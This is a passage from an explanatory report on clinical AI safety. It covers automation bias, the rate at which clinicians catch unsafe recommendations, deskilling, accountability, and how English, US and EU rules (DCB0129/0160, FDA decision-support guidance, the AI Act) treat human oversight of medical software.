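The ASSIST project aimed to build a safety case for using software from the same developer, Corti, in the Welsh Ambulance Service. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli (2022) point out that the Copenhagen trial did not investigate why dispatchers with the alert did no better than those without it. In their plan, the call operator makes the final decision. They list overreliance and loss of skill among the challenges of using AI in healthcare. They proposed to interview 15 to 20 staff and then test the software in simulation, measuring how quickly operators recognise a cardiac arrest and act, and how heavy their workload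 feels.

Some callers in Wales speak Welsh, and according to the plan there may be too few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train the software. The Danish results could not reveal this problem. Three of the plan's co-authors worked for Corti. Their involvement gave the project access to the development process, but it is also a reason to want an independent evaluation.

According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the team completed its interviews and began writing the safety case. It includes no measurements of how operators respond to the alerts, so it is still uncertain whether the barrier in Wales works.

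ASSIST was unusual in studying the whole setting in which operators would use the software. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects in the York programme and concluded that only ASSIST had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. This seems harsh on the SAM project, whose FRAM analysis had much the same aim. Some other projects studied how people interact with the technology. One, on shared control of cars, involved users in its evaluation, but Preston and colleagues do not count that as studying the wider system.

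### Whether routine use erodes skill

A clinician who can spot the software's bad recommendations today may be less able to after using it for a year. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

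If loss of skill caused the whole fall, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in 60 more patients per 1,000. Critics doubt that it did, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the later period. A heavier workload or a change in the patients is a simpler explanation for this than doctors losing more skill than the AI made up for, though that might have happened. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to flag something, which could be easier to reverse.

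The study also measured how well doctors work without AI. This is different from how well they catch its mistakes, but the two are related because a doctor has to keep searching the whole picture to notice a growth that the software did not highlight.

### How many errors reach the patient

The effect of a catch rate depends on how often the software gives unsafe advice:

errors that reach patients = recommendations × share that are unsafe × (1 − share of unsafe ones caught)

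Suppose an intensive care unit has four or five patients with sepsis at any time, and the software recommends a dose for each of them every four hours. That is about 10,000 recommendations a year. If 2 per cent are unsafe, the unit receives about 200 unsafe recommendations a year. The 2 per cent figure is close to the rate for the retrained AI Clinician, whose recommendations met the experts' definitions of unsafe in 1.9 per cent of recorded decisions.

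| Share of unsafe recommendations caught | Stopped in a year | Reaching patients in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 |
| 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 |

All three catch rates are realistic. The sepsis simulation's confidence interval just includes 90 per cent, and the mammogram readers scored between 20 and 46 per cent on misleading cases. A safety case that assumes 90 per cent when the true figure is 60 per cent understates the number of uncaught errors by a factor of four. To compensate, the developer would have to reduce the unsafe share from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

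Better software can even increase the number of errors that get through. If the developer halves the unsafe share to 1 per cent and clinicians still catch 90 per cent of the errors, 10 a year get through. But if clinicians come to trust the software more and catch only 60 per cent, 40 get through, twice as many as before. More errors get through than before whenever the catch rate falls below 80 per cent. A safety case should therefore not combine a catch rate measured with an early version of the software with an error rate measured with a later one.

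The calculation treats every unsafe dose as equally easy to catch. In practice, clinicians probably stop most of the absurd doses, so the errors that remain are believable. These may each do less harm, but they can continue for longer before anyone notices.

Stopping safe advice also has a drawback. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop 166 unsafe recommendations a year and about 2,840 safe ones, so 94 per cent of their objections would concern safe doses. A manager who reviewed the overrides could easily decide that doctors were obstructive and press them to accept more advice, which would probably also reduce the share of unsafe recommendations they stopped.

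### Who answers for an error that gets through

Tom Lawton, a doctor in Bradford who worked on the first York sepsis analysis, warned with colleagues in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks". The term, modelled on "heat sink", describes a clinician who takes the blame for a bad outcome in place of the people who built or bought the system, without having had enough understanding of the software's advice or control over how it was reached.

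*Artificial intelligence in health care*, which Lawton wrote with Habli and Porter, gives the philosophical basis for this objection. The paper concerns moral accountability, not legal liability. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they had control over it and sufficiently understood both the action and its likely consequences. A clinician meets both conditions for the final decision to follow the software's advice, but cannot change how the software reaches its conclusion and often cannot find out how it does so. Workload and growing reliance on the software also affect the final decision, and the clinician may have little control over either.

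The opposing view is that someone with professional duties to the patient must make the decision and be accountable for it. The same paper gives some of the best reasons for this view. Patients lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so the software may recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A clinician may also have good reason to disregard a bizarre blood result that the software treats as accurate. According to the paper, accountability also guards against complacency and supports the patient's trust. Clinicians would have less reason to check the software if a hospital told them it would never blame them for following it.

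Both sides can agree that a clinician should decide, but they differ over who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong. The objection to liability sinks is strong whenever the hospital has not made proper checking possible. Doctors in the sepsis simulation took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. Spending that long on each of 10,000 recommendations a year would take about two and a half hours of doctors' time a day, though some of this would replace reviews they already carry out. If a hospital allows only a few seconds per recommendation, it has no grounds for relying on the simulation's catch rate, and it is unfair to blame a doctor for failing to match it.

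Habli, Lawton and Porter want judgements of accountability to include developers and safety engineers. They accept that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for responsibility, so sharing the blame could leave no one answerable. Assigning specific duties in advance would reduce that risk. The developer could answer for the claimed rate of unsafe advice, and the hospital for giving clinicians the time and training to check the advice. The clinician would still answer for following advice that any competent colleague would have recognised as dangerous.

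Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that a duty to tell patients about the software could help hospitals and developers avoid accountability, because they could say that the patient knew the risks. He thinks they should reduce those risks before using the software, for example through silent testing, or not use it at all. This is a convincing argument against treating disclosure as a safeguard, since patients cannot check a dose. They might still want to know for other reasons.

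Hatherley also points out that experts often reject an algorithm's advice and rely on their own judgement. If so, blaming clinicians more heavily for following bad advice could make them ignore more good advice, as the dispatchers in Copenhagen may have done.

### Designs meant to strengthen the barrier

The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from a trial of warnings reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a score that averaged ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per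 cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a promising result, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If ChatGPT gives a wrong answer because a vital fact is missing from the record, the other models will lack that fact too and may show a green light. A doctor might then trust the wrong answer more than if there had been no light.

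The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Besides the studies by Jabbour and Nagendran and their colleagues, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with an explanation as well, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. A hospital could test whether its own doctors use the explanations by borrowing a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The researchers shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose without telling the doctors. Doctors who are just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones are probably not using them.

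The software's advice still influences doctors who commit to a dose before seeing it. In the sepsis simulation, all the doctors committed first, and they still changed their prescription nearly half the time. No comparison group saw the advice at the start, so the simulation cannot show how much committing first helped.

Access to a senior colleague looks more useful for junior doctors, who asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools might be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available. The colleague should ideally form a view before seeing the software's recommendation. Otherwise the recommendation may mislead both doctors, and the second check will catch far fewer errors than expected from its success rate alone.

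A conventional rule that flags very large dose changes would catch many of the extreme errors that doctors in the simulation also caught. Clinicians would then mainly have to catch believable errors, so a hospital would have to measure how often they catch those, and a catch rate of 83 per cent for absurd doses would no longer be relevant.

Before the software goes live, a hospital could use its own simulation suite to measure how often doctors catch the software's errors. If 30 doctors each faced two believable but unsafe recommendations among many safe ones, and stopped 54 of the 60, the estimated catch rate would be between about 80 and 95 per cent, treating the cases as independent. Repeating the test after six months of routine use, with new cases, would show whether the doctors had become less vigilant.

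## What the rules in England, the United States and the European Union require

None of the main rules on medical software in England, the United States or the European Union requires a hospital to measure how often its clinicians catch a machine learning system's errors. The rules cover much of the rest of the safety argument, but they divide the work differently between manufacturer, hospital and regulator.

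The closed-loop insulin pump described earlier shows the differences. Suppose its manufacturer also sells an advisory version, which displays a rate for a nurse to accept or reject. In early October 2026, the position was roughly as follows:

| | England | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a safety case required? | Yes, from both manufacturer and hospital, though the legal duty is weaker than it sounds | The FDA suggests one for infusion pumps | Not under that name, but the manufacturer must document its risk management |
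| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The manufacturer, then the hospital | The manufacturer, and the FDA when it authorises the device | The manufacturer, after a check by an independent body |
| What do the rules ask about the clinician? | Nothing specific to AI | Who the users are, what training they need and how much the device automates | From 2028, that people can understand, override and stop the system |
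| What happens when the model changes? | Both organisations review their safety cases | A new submission, unless the FDA has already agreed a plan for the change | A new assessment, unless the original one covered the change |

### England: two safety cases for one pump

The manufacturer follows the standard DCB0129 and the hospital follows DCB0160. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, both standards date from 2009, and the current versions, from 2018, include medical devices. The pump therefore needs both safety cases even if it is already approved as a medical device.

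Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves its safety case report. Senior managers then decide whether to accept the remaining risk and release the pump or put it into use.

The report draws on a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, its controls and the risk before and after them. For the pump, one hazard would be a glucose reading that belongs to another patient. On the NHS risk grid shown earlier, the manufacturer might rate this as major harm with medium likelihood, an unacceptable score of 4. A barcode match between patient and sensor might reduce the likelihood to low and the score to 3. The manufacturer can't lower the score further alone, because the match works only if nurses scan every new sensor. The hospital therefore needs the same entry in its own log. It might justify a score of 2 if it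 can show that nurses on its unit scan every sensor, but not if they keep a spare barcode taped to the bed to save time.

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* also requires a central group to review some suppliers' risk management plans, safety case reports and hazard logs before it authorises release. A hospital that buys a pump directly may not have this protection, in which case its own safety officer could be the first person outside the supplier to read the safety argument.

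Official pages differ on how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. But the papers for NHS England's review say that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which normally means considering them and having a good reason for any departure. Parliament has since provided stronger powers. A change in force since July 2025 replaces "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in force since February 2026 allows the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, so they do not yet affect the pump. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* says that NHS buyers routinely check for DCB0129, so the manufacturer's main reason to comply for now is commercial.

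The pump also needs approval as a medical device. An independent organisation checks the manufacturer's evidence, and the manufacturer registers the pump with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). To get approval, manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing device risks. It covers risks to users and the environment as well as patients, while DCB0129 covers only patients. An electric shock to a nurse would therefore belong in the device file but not in the NHS hazard log. Much of the other content in the two documents overlaps, but the device file is mainly for the manufacturer and the regulator, so the hospital may never see it.

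*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* generally tightened the rules on monitoring devices after sale from 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must report trends as well as serious incidents and corrective actions, according to the government's *Vigilance reporting requirements*. Trend reports are useful for a learned component because one episode of low glucose can have many causes, but a rise in such episodes across several hospitals may mean that the model no longer suits its patients. The manufacturer can detect the rise only if hospitals send it the data, and the developers Sujan and colleagues interviewed were already worried about this.

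If the manufacturer retrains the glucose predictor, the manufacturer and the hospital both have to reconsider their safety cases. Four updates a year across 100 hospitals would mean 400 local reviews. Hospitals can't approve a series of updates in advance under the standards, which were written when suppliers built and delivered software in one long sequence of steps.

### What the English review has found so far

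NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, partly because of AI, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported. It held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England will next report on the responses and propose how to approach the revision, so the 2018 versions still apply.

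The focus groups consistently found current enforcement of the standards insufficient and asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and a link with regulatory inspections. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and said AI governance was missing from them. Safety officers have a professional interest in keeping the standards, but the groups also included manufacturers, who bear much of the cost. The findings are good evidence that practitioners consider enforcement weak, but they don't show how many products in use lack a safety case.

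Having a safety case also doesn't show that the case is adequate. Neither of the two manufacturers in the AMLAS workshops had derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the wider system. Both could have produced a hazard log and a report without noticing this gap.

Others think the standards create too much work. The consultancy 8fold Governance complains in *DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2* that hospital safety officers repeat the manufacturer's assessment and ask for sensitive documents without a clear contractual right to them. It wants them to concentrate on local use, and wants lighter assessments for older, low-risk systems. The complaint about duplication is reasonable. If 100 hospitals each spent five days checking the pump maker's files, they would spend 500 days without learning anything about how their own nurses record steroids. But somebody independent should read those files.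 In the artificial pancreas safety case discussed earlier, a requirement mistakenly called for more insulin when glucose is low, and the people who wrote it did not notice. One thorough central review, shared with every hospital, would probably catch more such errors than 100 hurried ones.

The MHRA is separately reconsidering device regulation. In 2025 it set up a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The two efforts need to be coordinated, because making device updates easier would require hospitals to do more reviews under DCB0160.

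### United States: when advice counts as a device

The closed-loop pump is clearly a medical device under American law, so the FDA regulates it. The advisory version is less obvious, because a law from 2016 exempts some decision support software. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains the four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements.
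2. It works with medical information, such as a discharge summary or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The advisory version would fail at least three of these criteria. It reads glucose every five minutes, and the FDA counts readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, so it would fail the first criterion. For the same reason, the readings are not "medical information" under the second. The decision is urgent, so the nurse is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, as the fourth requires. A single recommended rate may also count as a treatment directive, which would fail the third.

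The FDA's examples show how much depends on timing and on the type of data:

| Exempt, or the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from daily blood results | Warns of deterioration from hourly heart rate and oxygen readings |
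| Lists next steps for a patient with pre-diabetes from laboratory glucose results | Checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low glucose |
| Estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

The devices the FDA lists also include software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional, as the Epic alarm does. The sepsis dosing recommender and the weaning predictor would probably be devices too, because both use repeated measurements to guide urgent decisions. Many hospitals adopted the Epic alarm before the FDA issued its first final guidance on decision support in 2022, so its adoption there doesn't show that hospitals ignore the current guidance. However, the guidance gives no timetable for dealing with alarms already in use.

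### The 2026 changes and their critics

The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

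The FDA also stopped assessing urgency separately under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth. The first version still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in one place, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The correction removed that text, although several examples still cite both criteria. The inconsistency makes little difference to manufacturers, because software that fails any one criterion is a device.

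Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the earlier guidance included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. They argued that the FDA had added conditions that the statute arguably did not contain, and that these held back innovation. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The same article notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

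The FDA's reading of the statute seems fair. The critics are right that the statute does not mention urgency, but it requires that a professional can review the reasons for a recommendation, and somebody with ten seconds to act can't do that.

DocNotes' blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that complex decision software can now escape oversight if its makers call it "support", avoid urgent uses and explain it well enough. It warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. The experiments described in the previous section support this concern. The FDA, citing a 2004 conference paper, reasons that automation bias increases when there is too little time to consider other information. That is plausible, but more time does not remove the bias. In the Pakistani trial, wrong recommendations misled trained doctors who had over 12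 minutes for each case. The fourth criterion also relies on explanations, which have not reliably helped clinicians reject bad advice. A doctor who had time to read the reasons for a wrong but believable antibiotic recommendation could therefore still accept it.

The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of device software on 7 January 2026, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. The decision support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document as an existing policy, which could confuse manufacturers.

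### What the FDA asks about an AI device

The fullest account of what to submit for a device like the pump is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft that the FDA issued in January 2025. It covers risk assessment, data, model development, validation, monitoring after sale and cybersecurity. The FDA wants evidence on whether the device works similarly well for people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. It also asks which settings a user can change, who may change them and how this could affect decisions. For example, if a hospital could move the pump's warning threshold from 4.5 to 4.2 mmol/L, the manufacturer would have to explain who decides and how the change would affect missed falls and false warnings.

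Under the draft, manufacturers would also describe the clinical workflow, the training users need and how much the device automates compared with current care. The pump's manufacturer would have to state that nurses no longer choose each rate. This could lead a reviewer to ask about handovers and loss of skill, but a description of the intended workflow doesn't show that nurses follow it.

The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Even final guidance is not binding. The separate FDA guidance that suggests a safety case for infusion pumps is not binding either, although a manufacturer that ignored it would have to satisfy the reviewers in some other way.

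The FDA decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the pump is safe and effective, but its review does not cover how each hospital will use the pump. American hospitals have no federal duty equivalent to DCB0160, so nobody has to show that a particular unit answers alarms within ten minutes. A hospital can still write its own safety case.

### Agreeing model updates in advance

A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. That would be slow for a model that improves with every batch of records, so Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers can use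 these plans on all three main routes to market. The routes are premarket approval, used for the highest-risk devices, 510(k) clearance, which relies on similarity to an existing device, and De Novo classification, for new types of device.

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan has three parts. For the pump, they might be:

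- Description of modifications: Once a year, the manufacturer retrains the glucose predictor on new records. The inputs, the output and the intended patients stay the same.
- Modification protocol: Independent testers check each new model on patients whose records the developers have never seen. The manufacturer releases it only if it meets the original limits on missed falls and false warnings, overall and for patients with kidney failure.
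- Impact assessment: The manufacturer weighs the benefit of newer data against risks such as worse predictions for rare patients, and explains how the protocol controls them.

Following the protocol can take a lot of data. As calculated earlier, showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent falls in glucose without a miss. At 200 falls per unit a year, the manufacturer would need new data from 15 units for every annual update. If falls in the same patient are as similar as in the earlier example, it would need nearly 60. A manufacturer with only ten customers might be tempted to reuse last year's test data. The FDA could prevent this by requiring the plan to specify new test data for each update.

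The FDA also allows plans for continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. Automatic updates would be hard to justify for the pump, because one could reach patients before anyone noticed a problem in the new data. The law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

A manufacturer seeking 510(k) clearance for a new device may compare it with one that has a plan, but must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, the FDA could judge new pumps against a version it had never reviewed, and standards could slip over a series of updates.

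A plan lets the manufacturer update the model without another submission, but it doesn't show whether the updated model suits a particular hospital's patients. An update that improves predictions on average across all customers could still make them worse on a unit that feeds patients in separate meals. The hospital would need advance notice of each update and time to run the new model silently before switching to it.

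### European Union: device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places closed-loop systems in its highest risk class. A notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices, must examine the pump before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and show that the remaining risks are acceptable given the benefits. The regulation doesn't mention a safety case, but a manufacturer could use one to organise the evidence. The advisory version would fall into one of the two highest classes, because a wrong insulin dose can kill or cause serious harm.

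The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. A learned component in a device that needs a notified body's assessment counts as high-risk AI. The manufacturer must then judge that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. A hazard log records similar judgements, although the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights.

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

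- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops "in a safe state".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so a nurse doesn't have to approve every insulin rate. A closed loop is possible if staff can monitor it and step in. Staff must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, which is harder than it looks because the safe state depends on the drug. For a vasopressor pump, it might mean continuing at the last rate until a nurse takes over.

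The EU AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is relatively weak. A manufacturer can easily document that nurses were trained to be aware of it, but trials of trained doctors suggest that many nurses would still follow wrong advice. A stronger rule would require the manufacturer to measure how often typical users catch planted errors. The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave one nurse eight pumps to watch might struggle to show that it had provided that support.

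The AI Act requires a new assessment when the model changes substantially. Changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which resembles the American system. Device law has a separate test, and the notified body must approve changes that could affect the safety of a device in the highest class. The pump maker could therefore need approval for an update that the AI Act alone would allow. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act also requires manufacturers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. The sepsis alarm has a similar problem when a hospital retrains it on patients whose treatment the alarm has already changed.

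These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as classifying emergency calls. The software that Copenhagen's dispatchers use would therefore probably have to comply before the pump does.

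Some manufacturers object to proving similar things under two laws, and the European Commission has partly accepted their objection. In December 2025 it proposed revising device law so that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply directly to medical devices. There is a good case for combining the paperwork, since one hazard analysis can serve both laws. But if the revision also dropped Article 14 of the AI Act, device law would have no equally explicit list of what a supervising clinician must be able to do.

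People who think the rules are too weak have less reason to worry about the delay for the pump than for lower-risk software, because the pump must still pass a notified body's examination in the meantime. They have more reason to worry about the Act's transitional rule, which generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that started selling the pump in July 2028 would therefore have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that made the pump safer.
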